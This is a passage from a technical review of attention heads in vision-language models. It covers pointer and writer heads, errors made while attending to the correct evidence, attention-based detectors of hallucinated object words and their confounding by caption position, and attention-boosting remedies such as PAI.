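Steering or masking a whole head does not show whether its output contains information about the object. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined attention and output separately. Models received several photographs mixed with unrelated text and had to choose, for example, the caption that best described the image containing a zebra. Only one photograph showed a zebra, but all four captions mentioned one.

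The researchers measured each head's attention at the last mention of the word "zebra". A pointer head is one that reliably gives the right photograph more attention than any other photograph. The best pointer head did this in 87 to 92 percent of cases, depending on the model, compared with 18 percent by chance.

To find writer heads, they trained a small network for each head to pick the right photograph from a pool of 1,200 using the head's output. The networks picked correctly in 47 to 60 percent of cases for the best heads and 8 to 10 percent for the median head. A trained network can therefore recover information about the photograph from a head's output, but the model may not use that information.

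In the four main models, all from the InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL families, only 35 to 47 of the top 100 heads by one measure were also in the top 100 by the other. About nine would overlap by chance. Even heads that pointed about equally well could differ fourfold in how often their output identified the photograph.

To see which heads the models needed, Park, Yu and colleagues divided them into those on both lists, those on the pointer list only and those on the writer list only. They used questions such as "In the image that contains a sofa, is there a bottle?" and set the outputs of the selected heads to zero from the word "sofa" to the end of the prompt. Removing heads on both lists had the most consistent effect across the four models. The researchers also ran the full test on LLaVA-OneVision-7B. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the removal of equally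 many random heads:

| Number of images | Accuracy before (%) | Both lists, 5 heads | Pointer only, 5 heads | Writer only, 5 heads | Both lists, 30 heads | Pointer only, 30 heads | Writer only, 30 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.1 | −12.3 | −1.1 | −0.3 | −21.3 | −13.2 | −1.7 |
| 5 | 68.5 | −10.0 | −0.5 | +0.3 | −15.6 | −7.5 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 63.7 | −6.9 | −1.3 | +1.3 | −8.8 | −1.7 | +1.0 |
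| 20 | 57.7 | −4.1 | −1.6 | +0.6 | −4.7 | −1.4 | +1.8 |

The answers are yes or no, so guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. With two images, removing 30 heads from both lists takes away most of the model's advantage over guessing. The effect shrinks with more images, partly because the model's accuracy is already closer to 50 percent before any heads are removed. Removing writer-only heads changes almost nothing, even though their outputs contain information about the right photograph.

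The comparison between the shared heads and the pointer-only heads is harder to interpret, because the shared heads are also the stronger pointers. In InternVL3.5-8B, the first five shared heads rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7 as pointers, while the first five pointer-only heads rank 5, 6, 12, 13 and 15. Some of the shared heads' larger effect could therefore come from better pointing rather than from writing. In tests on this model with at least five images and 25 or more heads removed, removing the pointer-only heads had at least as large an effect as removing the shared ones. The comparison with random heads is also imperfect, because those heads came from the whole model, while pointers and writers cluster in the middle layers.

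### A checklist for claims about visual heads

- **Selection.** A claim should specify the question, the images and the tokens whose attention the researchers measured, since each can change which heads they find.
- **Intervention.** Steering doesn't show that the model normally needs the heads. Setting their output to zero removes information from text as well as from the image, while blocking only their image attention is more specific.
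- **Random sets.** There should be at least 20 for each selected set, matched by layer, and more if the researchers try many selections. Kadir and Sonntag recommend matching them by image attention too.
- **General damage.** Masking other sets of heads that could disrupt the model should have much less effect on the visual task.
- **Questions that need the image.** In one set of mathematics problems, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 85.0 percent with a blank image and 82.5 percent with the real one, so a test based on those problems would say little about vision.
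- **Number and strength.** The result should hold for more than one number of heads and, for steering, more than one strength.
- **Relevance to hallucination.** A claim that the heads cause hallucinations requires a test on hallucinated words.

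## Heads that look at the right region when the answer is wrong

Masking tests show whether a model needs a set of heads on average, but they don't explain individual errors in which the model attends to the right part of the image and still answers wrongly. Researchers have reported such errors for receipts, altered logos and simple questions about whether an object is present. These errors matter for reducing hallucination because some remedies only move attention, which can't help much when attention is already in the right place.

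### Reading errors with attention on the evidence

In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied questions about text in images. They used VisualCoT, a dataset in which people have drawn boxes around the part of each image that contains the answer, such as the total on a receipt. They averaged attention across all heads in each layer, then compared how much went to image tokens inside and outside the boxes, separately for right and wrong answers.

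The deeper layers attended more to the evidence than to the rest of the image, even when the answer was wrong. In one example, they attended to the relevant text, but the model wrongly linked "logitech" with "nano receiver", two phrases that probably often appear together in its training data. *Magnifying What Matters* (2026) reports a similar result for text rendered as images. Attention to the evidence was almost as high for wrong answers as for right ones, and this was clearest in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking and Glyph.

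Liu, Chen and colleagues also calculated how often a random patch inside the box received more attention than a random patch outside it (chance is 50 percent). In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average over all 32 layers was 84.0 percent, and the best four layers (14, 15, 17 and 19) reached 92.1 percent. If both papers number the layers the same way, layer 14 also contains the model's top two localization heads.

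The curves for wrong answers are averages, so they don't show how many errors fit the pattern. Suppose evidence tokens receive six times as much attention as other image tokens in 60 percent of the errors, while in the other 40 percent the model misses the evidence and gives it no extra attention. The average is still four times as much. The examples of wrong answers also include partly correct ones, where attention on the evidence is expected.

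### Darkening the rest of the image

As a remedy, Liu, Chen and colleagues propose showing the model a second version of the picture:

1. Using about 100 examples with boxes, they find the 10 percent of layers whose attention best matches the evidence. They do this once per model.
2. For a new question, they average the attention maps of these layers, remove isolated peaks and smooth the result. This gives every pixel an evidence score.
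3. They multiply each pixel's brightness by 0.5 + 0.5 × score. A pixel with a score of 1 stays the same, and one with a score of 0 becomes half as bright.
4. They ask the question again with the new picture and tell the model to use only words from the picture, especially from the highlighted region.

The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the reference exactly, averaged over four collections of documents, receipts, infographics and photographs with text:

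| Model | Source of attention maps | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.5 | 49.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.4 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | itself | 73.4 | 78.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | itself | 69.3 | 75.8 |
| Gemma3-4B | itself | 56.6 | 61.2 |
| Gemma3-27B | itself | 69.3 | 75.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.3 | 83.2 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.3 | 82.9 |

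The average gain is 5.67 points. For half of the models, the researchers took the maps from Qwen2.5-VL-7B because extracting attention from the models themselves used too much memory. LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which gained the most, was one of these, so its gain doesn't show that it had found the evidence itself. The other four models used their own maps and gained about 5.5 points on average.

The gains don't show why the original answers were wrong. The vision encoder processes the darkened picture, so the language model receives different image tokens. The new prompt may also help, because it restricts the answer to words from the picture, which could by itself produce more exact matches. With the original picture, telling the models to focus on the relevant evidence changed accuracy by less than one point, but that prompt didn't include the restriction.

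### Five circles and the answer "four"

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, such as by adding a fifth circle to the Audi logo or a fifth leg to a dog, and asked models to count. Five closed models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, counted everything correctly in the original pictures. On the altered ones, they averaged 17.05 percent accuracy across seven kinds of task, and 75.7 percent of their answers were the correct answers for the familiar version.

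The researchers mapped final-layer attention from the answer to the image in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, to see where it attends when it makes this mistake. With the altered Audi logo, the model attended strongly to all five circles but answered "4". Their other examples include flags and three-legged animals. These are individual heatmaps, so they show that the mismatch occurs but not how often.

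The maps also may not show the attention that produced the answer. Vo and colleagues say they took the attention weights of the answer token. If they measured these at that token's position, the maps come from the step after the model chose the number.

### Focused attention and correctly placed attention

Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, give a rough idea of how common the mismatch is. Attention was concentrated on the relevant object in 15 percent of failures. In one such case, the model attended only to a chair and answered "No" when asked whether there was a chair. Attention was scattered in 22 percent of correct answers, often for questions about the whole scene, such as whether it is a rainy day.

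The researchers also tested whether the shape of the attention map was related to correctness on 3,090 questions, pooled over LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. Correctness had a correlation of 0.001 with the number of separate regions the model attended to and −0.012 with the entropy of the map, which is low when a few tokens receive most of the attention. Neither measure depends on where the object is, and nor does the spatial entropy that Kang and colleagues used. So sharp attention didn't predict a right answer, but correctly placed attention still might.

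In *Mind's Eye*, Sinha, Kanade and colleagues (2026) did find a relationship between where a model's attention falls and whether it answers correctly. Their benchmark consists of multiple-choice visual puzzles, such as mental rotation and paper folding, on which people average 80 percent and the best models score below 50. For 200 puzzles, they measured how much attention went to the picture of the correct option while the model wrote out its reasoning. The correlation between this attention and success was 0.34, or 0.41 after correcting for attention sinks in the image. Attention to the correct option therefore accounts for roughly 12 to 17 percent of the variation in success.

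When the model was right, the correct option received an attention score of 0.24 and the other options 0.16. When it was wrong, the scores were 0.18 and 0.17, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sinha and colleagues conclude that models can find the relevant information but fail to reason about it. Their figures for wrong answers don't fit this well, because the correct option received about as much attention as the others.

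Sinha and colleagues found no significant difference between how much a model attended to the wrong option it chose and how much it attended to the correct one. This is evidence against the possibility that the model simply attends to whichever option it has already decided on, which would produce the correlation even if attention didn't help the model answer.

The type of task may explain much of the disagreement with the studies of reading and counting. A model has to solve most of a multiple-choice puzzle before it can attend to the right option, but on a receipt it can attend to the line with the total and still misread the number.

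### Is the detail missing?

One possible explanation is that the head attends to the right region but its output lacks the necessary detail. For example, a head could attend to five circles and pass on only that they form an Audi logo, not how many there are. The difference between pointer heads and writer heads shows that attending to the right region doesn't guarantee an informative output.

Vo and colleagues tested whether the detail is present in LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small model with a 0.5-billion-parameter language model. They trained simple classifiers to distinguish four-legged from five-legged mammals, using the average of the model's vectors at three stages. They repeated this with plain drawings of four or five rectangles, for which there is no familiar number to fall back on. The table gives the accuracy, where guessing would give 50 percent:

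| Where the count was read | Animal legs (%) | Rectangles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 95.3 | 99.4 |
| After the projector | 91.2 | 98.4 |
| Last layer of the language model | 89.1 | 100.0 |
| The model's own answer | 49.7 | 65.5 |

The vision encoder clearly detects the fifth leg, and a classifier can still recover the count from the last layer. An image generator added the extra legs, so some of the accuracy on animals may come from traces of editing, but such traces can't explain the results for rectangles.

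However, the classifiers don't test what individual heads pass on. They took averaged vectors as input and were trained on about 5,600 labeled images, whereas the model needs the count at the position where it writes the answer. The heads that attend to the legs may not copy the count to that position.

### Does prior knowledge override it?

Vo and colleagues argue that the language model replaces visual information with memorized knowledge. LLaVA-OneVision-S answered "4" for 99.4 percent of the five-legged animals. A familiar context evidently makes the familiar answer more likely. In the five closed models, removing the background raised average accuracy from 17.05 to 38.14 percent and more than halved the share of answers that matched the familiar version. Writing the subject's name above the picture lowered accuracy by 4.5 points.

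Prior knowledge can't fully explain these errors. LLaVA-OneVision-S also got about a third of the rectangle questions wrong, although a classifier could read the count perfectly from the model's last layer. So the model has trouble using the count even without a memorized answer. Prior knowledge also doesn't explain why a model would misread the total on a particular receipt, since it can't have memorized that total.

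Mann, Xia and colleagues traced an error through the layers of PaliGemma-3B. The picture shows a dog on a surfboard. The dog has a red collar, but the model answered "No" when asked whether it was wearing one. Using the logit lens, they found that the correct answer, "Yes", became more likely up to layer 10 and then less likely by layer 14. This looks like a later step overriding an earlier one, but it doesn't show that prior knowledge was responsible. The model also gave "No" a probability of only 54.6 percent.

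The paper presents this as an example of excellent attention because the map had an entropy of only 0.321. By the paper's formula, an entropy that low means at least 90 percent of the image attention was on a single token. That token could be an attention sink, and the low entropy is weak evidence that the model examined the collar.

Feed-forward networks also help determine the answer. At the layer where right and wrong answers differed most, they accounted for 48 to 82 percent of the growth in the correct answer's lead, depending on the model. A head can therefore deliver useful information that a later feed-forward network fails to turn into the right word. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) describe this work more fully in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*. They acknowledge that they didn't use activation patching, so they can't say which component changed a particular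 answer.

### Are the attention maps misleading?

The map may also mislead, because what a model seems to see depends heavily on the choice of layers. When Liu, Chen and colleagues used only the final layer of Gemma3-4B, a patch with evidence scored higher than one without it 51.2 percent of the time, close to chance. With the best layers, the figure was 80.0 percent. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the figures were 75.2 and 85.2 percent. Vo and colleagues' heatmaps come from the final layer of that model, so they are probably somewhat informative, but they aren't the best guide to what it located.

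Summarizing the map also loses information. The entropy and the number of regions predicted correctness no better than chance, but a classifier trained on the full maps from all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B ranked a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 72.5 percent of the time.

Finally, even an accurate attention map may come from heads that the model doesn't need. Kadir and Sonntag found that Qwen3-VL-8B recognized objects just as well when the 100 heads with the most image attention couldn't access the image. Averages over a whole layer mix such heads with heads the model does need.

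### Tests that separate the explanations

Patching could show whether the heads' outputs lack the needed detail or a later part of the model overrides it. For the altered logo, a researcher could find a picture of five overlapping circles, without the car, that the model counts correctly, then copy the outputs of the heads that attend to the circles from that run into the run with the car. If the answer changes from "4" to "5", the original outputs probably lacked the count or expressed it too weakly. If the answer stays "4" and a classifier can read "five" from the copied outputs, something after those heads is blocking the information. Patching later heads and feed-forward networks could then locate the block.

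The researcher could check the maps by blocking the same heads' access to the circles in pictures where the model counts them correctly. If accuracy doesn't fall, attention in these heads is weak evidence of how the model counts, though other heads could be compensating.

The evidence so far points to different causes for different errors. Lietzow and colleagues identified heads that models need to answer from memory, but they selected those heads using correct answers. The classifiers of Vo and colleagues make it unlikely that the counting errors occur because the vision encoder misses visual detail. No comparable result rules out missing detail as a cause of the reading errors that Liu, Chen and colleagues describe.

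### When moving attention can help

Moving attention should help most when the model has missed the evidence, as may have happened in the failed Mind's Eye puzzles. If the heads already attend to all five circles, more attention only brings their output closer to a weighted average of the circles' value vectors. It can't add a count that those vectors lack, and it may not be enough to outweigh a strong memorized answer. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that strengthening heads that already favored the relevant region brought a negligible gain.

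Training a model to write down the locations of objects may work better. Molmo-72B, which can output coordinates, counted the legs of altered animals correctly in 48.9 percent of cases, and in 90.1 percent of the cases where it used coordinates. The model chose when to use coordinates, so those cases may have been easier. Asking the five closed models to locate each leg before counting raised their average accuracy only from 2.1 to 2.8 percent.

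Most of these errors also differ from object hallucination in captions. The model answered that the chair and the collar were absent when both were in the picture, whereas a hallucinated bench is not in the picture, so there is no correct region to attend to. More attention to the image could still help by strengthening the evidence for the objects that are there, but an attention map that looks well focused when the model writes "bench" is no sign that the bench exists.

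## Detecting hallucinated object words from attention

Attention may still help to detect hallucinations if it differs on average between words for objects in the image and words for hallucinated ones. A program could then flag likely errors while the model generates text, with little extra computation, because the model already computes the attention weights.

Such a detector gives each object word a score, which is higher for words more likely to be hallucinated. The correct labels usually come from CHAIR. The standard measure of detector quality is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated word scores higher than a randomly chosen grounded one. Suppose two hallucinated words score 0.9 and 0.4, and three grounded words score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The hallucinated word scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 83 percent. Random guessing gives 50 percent.

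Accuracy is less informative because most object words are grounded. In the captions that Zohrabi and colleagues collected from LLaVA-1.5-7B, a detector that labeled every object word as grounded would be more than 84 percent accurate.

### Adding up attention to the image

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, start from each head's image attention at the step that produces the object word, which they call the visual attention ratio (VAR). They average it over the H heads of each layer and add up layers 5 to 18:

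SVAR = (1/H) × sum of VAR(layer, head) over layers 5 to 18 and all heads

They chose these layers in LLaVA-1.5-7B because object words attend strongly to the image there, although the logit lens doesn't yet give meaningful words for the image tokens. They believe the model collects visual information in these layers and interprets it in layers 19 to 26.

The model described 2,000 COCO images, producing 4,397 grounded and 1,842 hallucinated object words. The hallucinated words had lower sums on average, and SVAR reached an AUROC of about 74 percent. This was 8.8 points higher than internal confidence, a method that scores a word by the highest probability the logit lens gives it at any image token in any layer.

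Jiang, Chen and colleagues then trained a small neural network on the image attention of every head in layers 5 to 18, which gives 448 numbers per word (14 layers × 32 heads). AUROC rose to 90.2 percent. A network that used only layers 0 to 4 reached 89.6 percent, and one that used all 32 layers reached 90.3 percent. Keeping the heads separate therefore mattered much more than choosing the middle layers.

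The best layers also vary between models. *HALMES* (2026) used image attention with four other features to flag segments of text in two newer models. Attention from all layers worked best in both, but the next best range was layers 13 to 24 in Qwen3-VL-8B and layers 25 to 36 in InternVL3.5-8B.

### How position reverses the comparison

Zohrabi and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same model and layers on 5,000 COCO images, counting only the 20 image tokens that received the most attention. On average, grounded words again attended to the image more than hallucinated words did. But at most caption positions, hallucinated words attended to the image at least as much as grounded words at the same position.

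Both results can be true because image attention falls for all words as the caption grows, and hallucinated words tend to come later. The following numbers are invented to show the effect:

| Words | Attention if early | Attention if late | Share that come early | Average attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 0.30 | 0.10 | 80% | 0.26 |
| Hallucinated | 0.32 | 0.12 | 20% | 0.16 |

The average attention is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.26 for correct words and 0.2 × 0.32 + 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.16 for hallucinated words. Hallucinated words have higher attention both early and late, but a lower average. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

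Repeated mentions also distort the comparison. Captions often mention a real object several times but usually mention a hallucinated one only once, and the model attends more to the image when it first mentions an object than when it mentions it again. At any given position, a larger share of hallucinated words than of grounded words are first mentions, which raises the hallucinated words' average attention to the image. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference between grounded and hallucinated words largely disappeared.

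Position therefore raises average attention for grounded words, while repetition raises it for hallucinated ones. When both are held fixed, attention averaged over heads and middle layers is of little use for telling whether the object is in the image, at least in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

### Attention to the earlier text

When a head's attention to the image falls, its attention to something else must rise. *PAS* (Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues, 2025) measures attention to the part of the caption that the model has already written. The prelim attention score (PAS) is the share of attention on these tokens, averaged over all heads in the first layer. On 5,000 COCO images, PAS reached an AUROC of 84.2 percent in LLaVA-1.5-7B, against 81.5 percent for SVAR. It was also better in Shikra (84.5 against 71.9 percent) but worse in MiniGPT-4 (85.6 against 88.0 percent).

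Hoang-Xuan and colleagues tested whether a model sometimes infers new objects from its own text instead of the image. They replaced the image with others, one for each of the 80 COCO classes, and measured the average change in the object word's score. Words that depended less on the real image were more often hallucinated, and this measure detected hallucinated words with an AUROC of 76.6 percent in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

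PAS is weaker evidence for this explanation, because attention to any other part of the input detects hallucinations almost as well. In the first layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, AUROC was 84.1 percent for attention to the image, 83.9 percent for the instruction and 83.1 percent for the token that marks the start of the text, with low attention indicating hallucination in each case. All four measures could just reflect the length of the caption, since longer text leaves less attention for everything else. The vectors at the text positions also contain no information from the image before the first layer.

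Chen, Yang and colleagues tested how well a detector would do if it used only the word's position in the caption. They scored first mentions only, so repetition couldn't affect the result. The table gives AUROC in percent:

| Model | Position alone | SVAR | PAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.4 | 81.1 | 84.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 83.2 | 81.4 | 83.4 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 88.5 | 88.7 | 89.1 |
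| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.9 | 79.3 | 77.1 |
| InternVL2-8B | 77.0 | 81.0 | 78.8 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 72.2 | 76.2 | 74.9 |

In the three older models, counting tokens works about as well as measuring attention. In the other three, SVAR is four to five points better than position, so total image attention seems to add some information there.

The two attention scores could still match position by coincidence, so Chen, Yang and colleagues also changed the captions. For objects mentioned in the fifth sentence or later, they removed all the earlier sentences and recalculated the scores. In a second version, they replaced those sentences with generic text, which removed the content but kept the object at roughly the same position. By comparing the two versions, they attributed 93 percent of the drop in SVAR's hallucination score and 98 percent of the drop in PAS to position.

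### What head-level attention adds

Zohrabi and colleagues' detector, HaloProbe, separates evidence inside the model from evidence based on an object word's position and repetition. For each of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 1,024 heads, it records how much attention the 20 most attended image tokens receive and how evenly that attention is spread among them. It records both at the step that produces the word and at the next step, which gives 4,096 numbers. It also uses the word's position, the number of times the caption mentions the object, whether this is the first mention, and three measures of the model's confidence.

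A network trained directly on these inputs could rely mostly on position, which is easy to learn. The researchers therefore balance the main network's training data by duplicating examples from the rarer class until grounded and hallucinated words are equally common for each combination of position and repetition. Position and repetition then no longer predict the label on their own. The network outputs f, the probability under this balanced data that a word is grounded.

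A second, very small network learns the prior g, which is the probability that a word is grounded given only its position and repetition count, at their natural frequencies. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(grounded) = f × g / (f × g + (1 − f) × (1 − g))

Suppose the evidence inside the model gives f = 0.3, which suggests a hallucination. If the word comes early and g is 0.9, the result is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) = 0.79, so the word is probably grounded. If it comes late and g is 0.6, the result is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.28) = 0.39, so it is probably hallucinated.

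HaloProbe reached an AUROC of 93.5 percent and an accuracy of 90.0 percent on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Of the words it labeled grounded, 92.5 percent were grounded, and it correctly labeled 95.8 percent of all grounded words. Since about 85 percent of the object words were grounded, these figures imply that it detected only a little over half of the hallucinated words, and that about 70 percent of the words it flagged as hallucinated were hallucinated.

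To find out what each input contributes, Zohrabi and colleagues replaced some of the inputs with random noise:

| Inputs kept | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| Position and repetition | 81.7 |
| Position, repetition and confidence | 82.8 |
| Position, repetition and attention | 92.9 |
| Attention and confidence | 92.1 |
| All | 93.5 |

Here "repetition" includes whether the word is a first mention. Adding head-level attention to position and repetition improves detection by 11.2 points, far more than adding confidence does. Leaving out position and repetition lowers performance by only 1.4 points, but position may still matter, because a network can probably infer it from thousands of attention values.

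A clearer test uses words balanced so that position can't predict the label. The main network still reached 87.7 percent, so the heads and confidence measures contain information beyond position. Training on balanced data barely changed this figure, which was 87.6 percent with natural data, but it raised accuracy on the balanced test from 72.5 to 77.6 percent.

Detection is hardest when a word's position is misleading. For hallucinated words at positions 10 to 30 and grounded words at positions 110 to 130, HaloProbe averaged 62.3 percent accuracy. A network with ordinary training averaged 52.7 percent, close to guessing. Even HaloProbe is therefore unreliable for hallucinated objects near the start of a caption.

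### Why averaging heads loses information

In *Role-Break in Attention Heads*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined individual heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. Within the same model and task, higher attention to the image indicated a hallucination for some heads and a grounded word for others. The direction of this relationship also changed between captions and the yes-or-no questions of POPE. Averaging the heads in each layer lowered AUROC in every setting, most for captions.

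Their method compares each head with its own normal behavior. They divide a head's attention among the system prompt, the image, the user's text and the model's own output. For grounded words, they compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each share. The deviation for a new word is

r = (share − μ) / σ

Suppose one head normally gives the image 10 percent of its attention and another gives it 40 percent, both with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the first rises to 16 percent and the second falls to 34 percent, each has moved three standard deviations, but their average is still 25 percent. A detector that used only the average would miss the change.

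A linear classifier on a version of these deviations, with three numbers per head, reached an average AUROC of 93.2 percent across six models and four benchmarks. That average includes yes-or-no questions, where position hardly varies, and captions in their natural word order. In a separate analysis, Wang, Jin and colleagues found evidence that the pattern isn't only an effect of position. They matched each hallucinated word with a grounded word at the nearest position, and selected the 10 percent of heads that deviated most in one half of the data. In the other half, these heads accounted for 21 to 33 percent of the total squared deviation, compared with 10 to 12 percent by chance. Removing the normal trend with position changed this share by only about three percentage points.

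### Scattered attention

If a real object occupies a particular region, attention should be more concentrated when the model names it. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Global Scores*, measured this with an attention dispersion score. For each layer, they average the heads' attention maps and keep the 10 percent of image tokens with the most attention. They group neighboring tokens and discard very small groups, which may be attention sinks. The score is

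ADS = (1 − m) × E

where m is the attention on the remaining groups and E is the entropy of the attention outside the top 10 percent, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the groups hold 0.6 of the attention and E is 0.8, the score is 0.32. If they hold only 0.2 and E is 0.9, it is 0.72, which suggests a hallucination.

A classifier that used the dispersion scores of all layers reached an AUROC of 0.86 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The full detector also used the similarity between the word's vector and the vectors of the best-matching image tokens. In the main comparison, it reached 0.88 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.94 in both Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL2.5-8B. It reached only 0.75 on yes-or-no questions from POPE. This weaker result is closer to that of Mann, Xia and colleagues, who found almost no correlation between scattered attention and wrong answers to such questions.

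Dispersion may also depend partly on position. If m is a share of the attention on all tokens, not only on image tokens, it will fall as the text grows, even if the pattern within the image stays the same. Nguyen and colleagues compared their detector with SVAR and other methods, but not with a detector that uses only position.

### Checking what the attended image tokens encode

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, examined the content of the attended image tokens. In layers 20 to 27 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, they found that words for real and hallucinated objects attended to the image by similar amounts, and that both focused on particular regions. When the model wrote "suitcase" for a real suitcase, the logit lens decoded the attended tokens into fragments such as "suit" and "lug". When the model invented a cell phone, it attended to a blurry patch, but the logit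 lens didn't decode the word there.

Their consistency check has four steps:

1. Treat a generated token as an object word if its average image attention in layers 20 to 27 is above 0.15.
2. Find the three image tokens that it attends to most in those layers.
3. Use the logit lens to read the most probable word at each of these tokens.
4. Flag the object word as hallucinated if none of the three words is close to it in meaning.

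On captions of 500 COCO images, the check had an F1 score of 0.79, compared with 0.68 for both SVAR and internal confidence. It should depend less on position than a sum of attention does because it uses the content of the image tokens, although its first step still uses an attention threshold. Internal confidence also reads words from image tokens, and Chen, Yang and colleagues found that its scores were only weakly to moderately correlated with position, which supports this expectation. But its AUROC in Qwen3-VL-8B was just 69.1 percent, so depending less on position doesn't guarantee good detection.

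### Image tokens that produce the false object

The consistency check assumes that the image tokens don't encode the false object. In *EAZY*, Che, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a case where they did. LLaVA-1.5-7B described a fruit stand with bananas and kiwis as having apples and oranges. For the tokens of each false word, the researchers selected the five image tokens that received the most attention, 14 in all, and replaced them with zeros. The new description no longer mentioned apples or oranges, and it added the kiwis. Replacing just three of the 14 had the same effect. The logit lens gave "apple" and "orange" at those three tokens, so a consistency check could have accepted both false words.

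To see how common this is, Che and colleagues collected 200 COCO images that reliably caused hallucinations. Zeroing the five most attended tokens removed 74 percent of the hallucinated objects. Zeroing eight removed about 80 percent of the hallucinated objects and about 10 percent of the real ones.

EAZY uses this difference for detection. It zeroes the tokens linked to an object word, generates the caption again and flags the object if it is missing from the new caption. The other detectors don't need a second caption. EAZY's accuracy on the 200 images was 78.8 percent, compared with 62.6 percent for internal confidence. EAZY can also correct captions by zeroing only the tokens linked to flagged objects. On 500 random COCO images, this lowered CHAIR_S from 49.6 to 38.8 percent in LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 32.8 to 26.8 percent in LLaVA-NeXT.

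These results show that a hallucination can depend on a few image tokens, so the language model's learned tendencies can't be the only cause. But object size may partly explain the contrast with real objects. A large object covers many image tokens, and most of them remain after eight are zeroed. The real objects whose words disappeared were mostly small or near the edge of the picture. Zeroing eight other image tokens would show how many hallucinated words disappear after any small disturbance.

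When Wang, Yang and colleagues masked the image regions the model attended to most, it stopped naming some false objects but kept naming others, attending to a different region instead. They attribute the first kind of hallucination to ambiguous visual evidence and the second to expectations from context, such as expecting a microwave in a kitchen. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the first kind was about twice as common as the second. Because many false words depend on what the model attends to in the image, low image attention is unlikely to be a reliable sign of every hallucination.

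### What a fair test must control

A detector should first outperform a simple model that uses only position and repetition. It should also be tested on grounded and hallucinated words from the same positions, with first mentions scored separately. HaloProbe's drop from about 92 to 88 percent on balanced data shows how much an ordinary test can overstate the performance of even a detector that uses every head.

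Comparing detectors also requires the same images, words and labels. SVAR's AUROC in LLaVA-1.5-7B is about 74 percent in its original paper but 81.5 percent in the tests of Hoang-Xuan and colleagues. For the same model, the share of hallucinated words is about 15 percent in Zohrabi and colleagues' data, 25 percent in that of Chen, Yang and colleagues, who counted only first mentions, and 30 percent in the original SVAR study. HaloProbe scored three points higher than the earlier head-level classifier, but on different images, so the difference could be due to the samples. Nguyen and colleagues labeled words with GPT-4o instead of CHAIR because CHAIR makes labeling errors.

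Trained detectors need two further checks. All words from one image should go in the same set, either training or test, as Wang, Jin and colleagues did, because words from the same caption are not independent. The test should also include prompts that change where in the answer hallucinations occur. Chen, Yang and colleagues found that detectors that depended on position performed close to chance on one prompt and were less reliable when the false objects came earlier in the answer.

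## Raising attention to the image during generation

A detector can flag a false object word, but the caption still has to be corrected. Another approach is to prevent the error by raising attention to the image while the model writes. These methods need no training, and several roughly halve the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that contain a false object. However, it isn't clear why they work, and one group found that raising image attention in hallucination heads had no effect.

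### PAI

In *Paying More Attention to Image*, Liu, Zheng and Chen (2024) proposed PAI, which many later methods build on. In an earlier test, they removed the image and kept only the text before a false object word, and the model still produced the same false word in a substantial share of cases. They call this text inertia.

PAI makes two changes to counteract it. The main one applies to the raw attention scores, before the softmax. For every image token, PAI replaces the score s from the current position with

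new score = s + α × |s|

and leaves the scores of text tokens as they are. The researchers set α to 0.5 for LLaVA-1.5. For a head with only two image tokens and one text token, the change could look like this:

| Token | Score before | Weight before (%) | Score after | Weight after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image token A | 2 | 26.5 | 3 | 49.3 |
| Image token B | −1 | 1.3 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Text token | 3 | 72.1 | 3 | 49.3 |

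The image's share of the head's attention rises from 28 to 51 percent, nearly all of it on token A.

PAI applies this rule to every head in the layers it changes. Liu, Zheng and Chen argue that selecting heads is unnecessary because heads with low attention to the image change less. Under their formula, this is true only for scores near zero. A score of −4 rises to −2, which multiplies the token's weight before normalization by 7.4, whereas a score of 1 rises to 1.5, which multiplies it by only 1.6. In a head whose image scores are mostly negative, PAI therefore also spreads attention more evenly over the image.

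The other change reduces the influence of the preceding text. PAI runs the model a second time without the image and combines the two predictions:

p = γ × p(with image) − (γ − 1) × p(without image)

Suppose the model gives "bench" a probability of 0.30 and "tree" 0.25 when it has the image. Without the image, it gives "bench" 0.70 and "tree" 0.05. With γ = 1.1, the usual setting, "bench" scores 0.33 − 0.07 = 0.26 and "tree" scores 0.275 − 0.005 = 0.27, so the model writes "tree".

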